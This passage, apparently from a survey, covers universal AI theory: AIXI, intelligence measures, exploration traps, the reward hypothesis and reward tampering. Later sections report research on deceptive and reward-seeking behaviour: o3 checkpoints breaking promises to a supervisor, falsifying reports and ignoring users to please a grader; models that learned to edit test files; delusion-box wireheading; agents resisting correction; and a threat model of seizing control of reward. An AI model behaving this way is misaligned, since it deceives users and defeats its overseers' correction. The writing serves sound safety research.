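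Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum is over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. The limit of 1 keeps every total finite without a discount factor. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, and a discount factor γ would have given a different one for each value of γ.

The two boxes illustrate what the score averages. They give a reward of 0.25 for each left press and 0.5 for each right press, so that the total over two presses stays within the limit.

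| Policy | Total in the 3-bit box (weight 1/8) | Total in the 5-bit box (weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right after a zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5/64 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 0 | 4/64 |
| Left or right at random | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3/64 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 2/64 |

The top row shows the policy of AIXI, which by definition no agent can outscore. Always pressing left beats random pressing without using the reward, because it happens to suit the simpler box. This advantage should largely disappear over all computable environments, since the mirror image of a simple box is usually about as simple.

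The weights reflect how complex an environment is to describe, which can differ from how difficult it is. An intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is easy but has a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank Deep Blue below a simple learner that records the average reward after each pair of observation and action, usually takes the action with the highest average, and acts at random one time in ten.

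A longer memory and some foresight would raise that learner's score. The paper's example is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward at every step, while climbing brings nothing until the agent slides down. Over the same two steps, climbing and sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting, but a learner that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom except when it climbs by chance. The paper leaves open how well a human would score.

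The measure does not restrict how an agent works internally. An agent merely conditioned by rewards can score well if its habits happen to be good, even though the framework describes maximising reward as the agent's goal. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) point out that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. The most accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a goal system that converts the environment's state into rewards. For simplicity, they made the goal system part of the environment and, like Sutton and Barto, kept it out of the agent's control.

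### The cost of running it

Nobody can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. No algorithm can compute K for every environment, because some programs run forever without producing their next output and no algorithm can identify all of them. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, AIXI is an agent function that is not feasible for any machine.

Hutter also defined a computable version. It considers only programs of at most l bits, gives each one time t per step, and follows the one for which it can prove the highest expected reward. In a formal sense that Hutter defines, this version is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits. But it needs time of the order of t × 2ˡ to compute each step. With l = 100, that is about 10³⁰ times as long as those agents take, so it falls far short of bounded optimality, which compares programs on the same machine.

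More practical approximations restrict the mixture to a manageable class of models and sample possible futures at random. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls incomputability the main problem for both AIXI and the score. It says the existing approximations are still impractical, but suggest that with the right algorithms the score can improve continuously with more computing power and data.

### Traps and the end of exploration

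AIXI is incomputable, and it is also not clearly the right ideal to approximate. Hutter himself described an environment that no agent can be sure to handle well. The agent chooses between two buttons, and its first press permanently fixes its reward at either 1 or 0 for every later step. A second environment swaps the buttons' effects. Whichever button an agent presses first, it earns nothing in one of the two environments, where an agent that knew the environment would earn the maximum. No agent can therefore come close to the best possible total in every environment.

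Legg and Hutter argue that such a failure need not count against an agent's intelligence. In their example, a man points to one ten-dollar note after another, asks "Yes or No?", and gives the player the note for each "Yes". After twelve rounds any sensible player will say "Yes" again, but in the thirteenth the man shoots players who do. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

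Hutter suggested counting a fatal press as one wrong decision and then comparing the agent with the best it can still do. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) made this precise in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let dₙ be the gap, after n steps, between the value of the best policy from the current history and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if dₙ approaches 0 in each of them. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of d₁ to dₙ approaches 0 in each of them, which allows it to keep exploring forever, but less and less often.

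Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met the weak standard in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it does not, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can. AIXI eventually stops exploring because an experiment means losing some reward now, and it won't experiment once that loss exceeds the gain it expects from the information. The agent in the earlier two-press problem could give up on the better button for the same reason.

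Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could do better, even if all environments were deterministic and computable.

| Standard | What they proved |
|---|---|
| Strong | No agent meets it, if its discounting is computable |
| Weak, for a computable agent | No agent meets it |
| Weak, with a constant discount factor | An agent that is not computable can meet it |
| Weak, with a horizon that grows with age | For at least one such way of discounting, no agent meets it |

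The result for the strong standard follows from a simple example, a box with two buttons. Pressing left gives a reward of 0.5, pressing right gives nothing and the discount factor is 0.9, so always pressing left has a value of 5. An agent about to press right three times in a row can expect at most 0.9³ × 5 ≈ 3.6, so a strongly optimal agent must at some point stop doing this for good. If the box is changed so that, after that point, three right presses in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further right press, the agent never discovers the new reward because it never makes those three presses. Its expected value remains at most 5, although pressing right from any moment on would be worth at least 0.9³ × 10 ≈ 7.3.

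For computable agents, the proof uses a close relative of Gold and Gaines's frustrating environment.

The horizon matters because some options pay off only after a long time. Lattimore and Hutter give the reward at step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so after t steps half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t. To find out whether an option pays off on that scale, the agent has to stay with the option for about as long as the agent has already lived. Doing this repeatedly means exploring for a substantial share of its life. Legg and Hutter had found almost the same weighting attractive, partly because people also seem to plan about as far ahead as they have lived.

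These proofs assume an agent that doesn't act randomly. As in Gaines's theorem, randomness can help. Suppose an agent at the changed box presses right at random with probability 1/∛t at press t. The chance of three such presses in a row is about 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, such runs keep occurring, so the agent finds the hidden reward. The expected loss from exploring at any given moment still approaches 0 over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent that meets the strong standard.

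An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal even under the strong standard, as it does under near-optimality in polynomial time. Lattimore and Hutter thought this unavoidable in environments that do not let an agent recover from its mistakes. Counting trapped agents as optimal makes the guarantee hard to value, because the exploration that the standard requires can lead an agent into a trap.

### When the prior decides

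Hutter wrote in 2000 that AIXI depends slightly on the choice of universal Turing machine. He did not count this among its important features, since any universal machine can run another's programs through a translating program, so the choice changes every complexity by at most a constant. But a translator of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In the two-box example, a machine could use 3 bits to describe the box that pays for right and 5 bits for the box that pays for left. Pressing right would then be worth 0.8 and pressing left 0.1, so AIXI would start on the right.

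In that example, a single reward corrects any mistake. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed priors that give every computable environment some weight but under which AIXI never corrects its mistakes. Given any computable policy, they build a *dogmatic prior* that puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives 0 reward forever after the first departure.

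Suppose the policy is to press right in the original two-button box, where the average reward is 0.8 for left and 0.4 for right. In a simplified version with only two hypotheses, the agent assigns probability 10/11 to the trap and 1/11 to the ordinary box. Pressing right has an expected reward of 0.4 under both hypotheses. Pressing left has an expected reward of at most 1/11 × 0.8 ≈ 0.07. The agent therefore presses right, and because both hypotheses predict the same results for right presses, those results never change the probabilities. The agent presses the worse button forever, though each press is the correct decision given its beliefs. Under the general construction, AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects very little reward from following it.

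Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* is for an agent with a fixed lifetime. If the agent presses a left or right button ten times, every environment has 1,024 versions, which differ in the presses at which the two buttons swap their effects. The prior gives these versions equal weight, so the agent can't learn from what it has seen which button will be better next, and every policy is optimal. They admit that the machine behind this prior is unnatural, since its programs must all be longer than the agent's lifetime.

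The results also undermine the intelligence score. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the score uses a different prior from AIXI's, and any computable policy, even Deep Blue's, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy, not just AIXI, is *Pareto optimal* when the class contains all computable environments. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. The result holds because any policy that chooses differently gets less reward in some environment.

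Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that AIXI performs optimally wherever a general agent can, including in bandit problems. This is true of a Bayesian agent whose mixture contains only environments of a suitable class, but AIXI's mixture also contains environments with traps. An unlucky prior can give these enough weight to stop AIXI from learning about an ordinary environment. A natural choice of universal machine might exclude such priors, but Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of settling which machine that would be.

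### Replies since 2012

One reply is to change how the agent explores. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves the claim in its title for finite and compact classes of environments. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis consistent with its experience. It would press left immediately at the box with the supposed trap, because the ordinary box offers 0.8.

Thompson's rule for choosing treatments offers another way. In 2016 Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter extended it to general environments. The agent draws one environment at random using its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the example, it draws the ordinary box one time in eleven. When it does, it presses left and sees a flash, which proves there is no trap and removes the dogmatic belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*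 (2025) names Thompson sampling as a way to alleviate AIXI's failure to become optimal under a bad prior.

This is only a partial reply. If the trap is real, the optimistic agent will press left immediately, the agent using Thompson sampling will do so eventually, and each will earn nothing from then on. The agent with the dogmatic prior would have kept earning 0.4 per press. Which agent does better depends on how common traps are, which is again a question about the prior.

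In 2024 Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt brought the theory together in a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Since then, *Quantum AIXI* has reformulated the agent in terms of quantum information, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) is an attempt at a universal agent that, like Q-learning, uses no model of the environment.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines mixtures whose probabilities add up to less than 1, a case the two-box example left out. Suppose there is a third program, also of 5 bits, that produces no output after the first press. The three scaled weights are now 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the probabilities of all possible second rewards add up to only 5/6. Some researchers interpret the missing sixth as the agent's chance of dying. It contributes nothing in AIXI's formula, which makes it equivalent to a reward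 of 0. That is the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if they lie between −1 and 0, in which case AIXI would prefer actions that might end its life.

The paper also considers treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and calculates values with the Choquet integral, a method for incomplete probabilities. It doesn't require the goal to be given as a reward, so its agents can rate whole histories with a utility function. It proves that an optimal policy still exists if that function is continuous.

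## What a reward number can express, and whether learners seek it, 2004 to 2026

An agent that rates whole histories can have goals that an agent that adds up a reward for each step cannot have. Under the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, nobody needs those extra goals, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

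This claim is only that every goal can be expressed as a reward. It does not imply that an agent trained on the reward will come to pursue the goal, or even the reward itself. A reward can define a goal perfectly while an agent learns nothing from it. In the 31-state combination lock, for example, a Q-learner needs over two billion presses to find the reward.

### Tasks without a reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the claim about what a reward can express. They distinguished the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent, and considered three ways to specify a task. A *trajectory* here is a fixed-length sequence of states and actions.

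| The designer specifies | For example | A reward captures the task if |
|---|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Any of the shortest routes to the goal | all acceptable policies have the same value and all others a lower one |
| An ordering of policies | Reaching the goal, then standing still, then walking into a fire | the policies' values follow the ordering |
| An ordering of trajectories | Reaching the goal in under 30 steps is better than never reaching it | the trajectories' discounted rewards follow the ordering |

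They considered only *Markov rewards*, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. They proved that each of the three types includes tasks that have no such reward.

Take a box that alternates between states A and B whatever the agent presses. The task is to press the same button in both states, no matter which. (The published proof uses the opposite task, a different button in each state, but swapping the labels on the buttons in B turns one into the other.) Suppose that in A the left button pays w and the right button x, and that in B they pay y and z. One visit to each state then earns:

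| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left in both | yes | w + y |
| Right in both | yes | x + z |
| Left in A, right in B | no | w + z |
| Right in A, left in B | no | x + y |

The two acceptable policies together earn w + x + y + z, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies y and z by the same factor. A Markov reward scores each press separately, but in this task whether a policy is acceptable depends on the combination of presses. For the same reason, no Markov reward captures the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

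Including the last button pressed in the state removes the obstacle, because a reward of 1 for repeating that press then works. The reward in this example therefore needs memory, but it can still be a single number.

Some failures depend on how strict the designer is. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to press right in both states. A reward of 1 for every left press gives that policy 0 and the other three 1 or 2, so the unacceptable policy ranks last, as intended. But if the three acceptable policies must tie exactly, both buttons must earn the same reward in each state, and the unacceptable policy then ties with them.

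Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. People's goals are not random sets of policies, so these results are weak evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, so designers can check in advance. They need to know the agent's environment to do this, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both.

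### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles whose outcomes are histories. Of their five axioms, the first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, and the fifth is new.

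| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Holding that justice and mercy can't be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples |
| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into both options, with the same odds, leaves the preference unchanged | Preferring an apple to a banana, but "banana or chocolate" on a coin toss to "apple or chocolate" |
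| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst outcome is exactly as good as the one in the middle | Refusing even the smallest risk of a crash to save time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but not reverse it | Wanting left after left, but right after right |

The preferences satisfy all five exactly when there is a utility u such that

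u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is the first step, h is everything after it and r(t) is a Markov reward. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step, which lets one formula cover total, average and discounted reward.

The fifth axiom is the one that the same-button task breaks. It follows from the formula that, for any two continuations g and h,

u(t·g) − u(t·h) = γ(t)[u(g) − u(h)].

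Let g be a left press in B and h a right press in B. If the agent pressed left in A, g is better, but if it pressed right in A, h is better. So u(g) would have to be greater than u(h) in the first case and less than u(h) in the second, which is impossible because u(g) and u(h) have the same values in both cases.

The first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. They guarantee a utility for every history, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility from that step. However, computing this reward may require remembering the whole history.

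The theorem gives the conditions a goal must meet to be expressed as reward, but leaves open whether real goals meet them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts the axioms, often without noticing, and so excludes goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Psychologists have also shown many times that people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people choose is separate from the goals they are choosing for. That is a fair reply to experiments in which people make mistakes, but it is less convincing when people stand by their choices after reflection.

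### Several aims at once

Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Combining these into one number requires an exchange rate between them. An operator who gives safety absolute priority has no such rate, so the operator's preferences violate the continuity axiom.

Several reward functions together can express tasks that a single one cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Two are enough for the same-button task. The first reward gives 1 for pressing left in A and −1 for pressing left in B, the second gives the reverse, and neither total may be negative. Pressing the same button in both states gives totals of 0 and 0, while pressing different buttons gives a total of −1 on one of the two rewards.

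Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra expressiveness always comes from breaking one of the axioms. Suppose the taxi must earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a trip on average. Plan A earns 20 and uses 10 units, and plan B earns 40 and uses 12. The operator prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss replaces the chosen plan half the time with plan C, which earns 10 and uses 8. Choosing A then earns 15 and uses 9 on average, while choosing B earns 25 and uses 10. Both are within the limit, so the operator prefers B. Adding the same chance of plan C to both options reverses the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

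By their definition, the operator's aim is therefore not a goal. But wanting to limit average energy use is ordinary, so the reply protects the hypothesis by narrowing what counts as a goal.

Attitudes to risk raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is the average total minus c times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance. This policy is better if c is more than 2, but it requires remembering the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state.

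The repair yields the right policy in this example, but it can't reproduce every preference of an agent that dislikes variance. With c = 3, a guaranteed total of 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed total of 3 scores 3. A coin toss between them has an average of 2 and a variance of 1, so it scores −1. Adding memory can't help, because an expected value is never lower than both of the values it averages, and a designer who wants to penalise variance itself has to give up the reward hypothesis.

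### Is reward enough?

Sutton also co-wrote a bolder proposal about learning, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). It suggests that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as knowledge and perception, can be understood as serving the goal of maximising reward. If so, an agent that learns to maximise reward by trial and error in a rich enough environment could acquire most or all of these abilities along the way.

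TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismissed the proposal as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it rested on assertion instead of specific evidence. The complaint is partly justified, because any fixed policy maximises some reward, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other. The proposal is informative only if the reward is simple and a learner could discover the right behaviour in a reasonable time, and the second condition is an empirical question.

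Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to relying on a single number. One problem arises when priorities change. Suppose a taxi can take a route that takes 10 minutes and uses 5 units of energy, or one that takes 14 minutes and uses 2 units. If a minute and a unit count equally, the totals are 15 and 16, so the first route is better. If energy then counts double, the totals become 20 and 18, so the second is better. An agent can work out the new ranking at once if it has stored time and energy separately, but not if it has stored only the totals 15 and 16.

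A defender of *Reward is enough* could answer that if priorities often change, an agent that keeps separate records will get more reward, so reward will favour keeping them. That may well be true, but an agent would still have to discover this through trial and error.

### Reward as the trainer's tool

Even if reward produces a capable agent, the agent may not be trying to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. His argument concerns methods that raise or lower the probability of actions according to the reward that followed, as the simplest training rule for language models does.

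If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, perhaps "if there is rubbish in front of me, pick it up". That processing was about rubbish, not the button, so the robot develops a tendency to deal with rubbish. It might later work out what the button does, but its training has given it no reason to want the button pressed. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen button-pressing at the expense of tidying, so a robot that aims at tidy rooms would leave the button alone. In this account, as in Bush and Mosteller's, reward is an operator that changes the agent, although the agent here is far more complicated than a single probability.

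Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, agents that seek reward, the goal or red things do equally well. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

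He also thinks the convergence theorems do not settle the matter, because they apply to agents that try every action in every state, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition, but doubts that any trained system approaches it.

Some of the disagreement is about whether the aim belongs to the training algorithm or to the policy it produces. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once training stops, the policy acts without learning. The algorithm can maximise reward while the policy aims at something else. The two aims are easy to confuse because people learn and act at the same time.

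### The case for reward-seeking policies

The other side argues that enough training will remove the difference. A policy that earns the maximum reward in every training situation behaves there exactly as if it sought reward, whatever its internal workings. The more varied the situations are, the fewer other aims could produce this behavior, because red objects and tidy rooms go with reward in only some tasks, while satisfying the scorer earns it in all of them. Suppose the tests that score a model's programs wrongly reject what the user asked for in 5% of tasks. A model that always writes what the user asked for earns an average reward of at most 0.95 per task, while one that works out what the tests will accept can earn 1.

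Turner concedes part of this. He wrote in 2022 that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward, though it would strengthen the rewarded activities just as much, and that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did then, because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement begins and so do not have to discover it during training.

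### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can distinguish a trained model that aims at reward from one that aims at the intended task only where the two aims conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour is guided by its beliefs about what its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

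Telling the model what the grader wants might make it suspect a test. The researchers instead trained it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set, for example, the grader favours a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python and users favour explicit loops. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. Each set went to a separate copy of the model, and the documents never describe a model acting on them. The measure is

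gap = (rate of compact lists if the grader favours them) − (rate of compact lists if users favour them).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has −100, and one that ignores both has 0. It matters that the grader and users want different things because, in earlier trials that gave only one party's preferences, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same.

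To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but on three of the four sets of coding tasks it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader.

They then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or invented European laws. When neither party was the grader, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents of every kind. The evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main sets.

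The clearest numbers come from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can finish its coding task only by using it. In the documents for this test, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but the grader favors finishing the task by any means.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
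|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 trials. A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late checkpoint.

These results are hard to explain if reward is only an operator. The documents came with no reward for breaking or keeping promises. They only gave information about what earns reward, as the unrewarded first flash does in the two-press problem. Such information changes what a maximiser does next but does not change a conditioned response. In this respect, the late checkpoint behaves more like the maximiser.

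Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks that they learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

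The figures have other possible explanations, because further training on documents may change more than one belief. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The rise over training was measured in a single run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, so a gap near zero in another model would prove little.

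Evidence from inside a model avoids some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found its model Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so that representation had been helping it earn reward.

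None of this establishes that a model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers a model that satisfies its grader only to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further modification. It also covers models that finish the task, as the promise-breakers did, whereas Turner's reward optimiser would give up the task to get the reward. A late o3 checkpoint came close to doing that in one transcript. The user asked for an odd number, the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly disregarded the request in order to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it shows that such a choice can happen but not how often.

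## Agents that are part of their environment, 2011 to 2026

Whether an agent aims at reward matters most when the agent can alter whatever produces the reward. The models described so far mostly exclude this possibility. In them, the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and no action can change how its sensors work, how its reward is computed or its own program. A real machine may be able to alter its sensors, its memory and the computer that calculates its reward, because these are all physical objects.

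### The delusion box

In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau placed a *delusion box* between the environment and the agent. Every observation passes through the box, and part of each action is a program that the box runs on the observation. Initially, this program leaves observations unchanged. The agent doesn't know at first that it has the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to believe that it does.

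They compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but score their histories differently.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Replaces the reward with 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match a goal, the sooner the better | Forges matching observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each observation it predicted correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
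| Knowledge-seeking | How much its observations have ruled out | Avoids using it for long |

Let P be the probability that the reward-seeking agent assigns to having a delusion box, and r the average reward it can expect without using one. Using the box yields at least P × 1. Leaving it alone yields at most P × r + (1 − P), since no environment pays more than 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

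P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.8, as in the two-button box, the threshold is 0.83. The goal-seeking agent needs far less evidence, because in this model each step of delay halves the value of success. If two forged observations are enough and real success takes ten steps, it uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from forgeries because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

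An agent that learns only by conditioning can also come to tamper with the light. Suppose an agent using the linear reward-inaction scheme can either press the left button, which gives an average reward of 0.8, or tamper with the light, which always gives a reward of 1. If q is its probability of tampering and a is its learning rate, q changes by 0.2aq(1 − q) on average at each step, so it tends to rise. But this agent has to try tampering by chance before it can learn to do it, whereas a planner can work out in advance that tampering would be rewarded.

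In a second model, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case in which the program is either intact or replaced by one that always sets the reward to 0. The best reward-seeking agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Such an agent avoids the delusion box, but it has no reason to do anything for its designer beyond finding things out.

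### Two routes to a reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed these motives with *causal influence diagrams*. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, facts about the world and rewards, with an arrow wherever one node directly affects another. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Even then, the agent may have no such reason, because the influence along the path may be zero.

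In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action affects the next state, and the state determines the reward. If the reward function is a program on a nearby computer, an action can also increase the reward by changing the program.

Their example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

θ₁ × (number of diamonds) + θ₂ × (number of rocks).

The user wants a reward of θ₁ = 1 for each diamond in the goal area and θ₂ = −1 for each rock, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The values are corrected if the agent visits the user's square, and two other squares let the agent flip them itself. An agent that maximises future reward sets both values to 1 and collects both diamonds and rocks. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 per step, while the intended reward function would give −1.

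In "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced learning agent would probably discover such a route. In their example, a box displays a number representing how well things are going in the world, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. All the agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is correct by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

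The agent risks little reward by running the test compared with what it might gain. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, the box shows 0.6 and 100 steps remain. Even if the agent loses a whole step's reward of 0.6 by testing, its expected gain over the other 99 steps is about 0.1 × 0.4 × 99 ≈ 4. If the card works, the agent has a reason to keep it there and to stop anyone from removing it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that the agent would keep using resources to make its reward more secure, with catastrophic results for people who need those resources.

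The paper's stated assumptions are open to dispute. It assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do, plans rationally under uncertainty and has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis. It also assumes that the agent loses little by running the test, that intervention is possible, and that the agent can outmanoeuvre the people who would stop it.

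Turner argues that training does not generally produce agents that aim at reward, which challenges the basic premise that the agent plans to maximize the reward its hypotheses predict. The o3 experiments weaken this objection, though siding with a grader is much less extreme than seizing control of one. The assumption about bias may also be wrong, since a system that starts with human concepts might find "do the task well" a more natural hypothesis than anything about cameras. And an agent that cares only about the next few rewards would gain little from a long struggle to secure them, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne acknowledge.

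### Judging the future by present standards

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. He had the agent judge each possible future by the agent's current reward function. An ordinary agent at step k adds up R(sₜ; θₜ), the reward for each future state sₜ according to the reward function at step t. Schmidhuber's agent adds up R(sₜ; θₖ) instead, so changing the function later would not in itself increase its total.

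Changing an agent's reward function would change what the agent does later. An agent that takes this into account when it plans has a reason to protect its present function. For example, an agent that wants rocks would get fewer of them if its later self collected diamonds instead. An agent that plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues compare both versions with two designs that learn what the user wants.

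| Design | Behaviour in the grid | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Present function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | It resists correction |
| Present function, ignoring later changes | Does not avoid the user, and gathers diamonds | It does not guard its function against accidents |
| Infers the intended function from the user's data | Goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds | The designer must specify how the data relate to the user's wishes |
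| Uses the function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | It may ignore a correction that the safe policy would not have led to |

Agents that use their present reward function can also undo their own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and removing them after a correction. The two learning designs plan ahead for what the user may want, but this gives them a motive to find out what that is. Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as one way an agent might do this.

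All four designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

None of these designs is enough if the function stays intact but receives false information. A self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that the car has arrived, and stop driving. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens.

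One answer is to base the reward on the entire history and give it only while the agent follows a specific policy that accomplishes the task. This works in theory, but a designer who could write such a reward could usually install the policy directly. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed making the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead. An agent that covers its lens with a picture can still infer from its earlier observations where the real diamond is, so the picture does not necessarily raise its reward.

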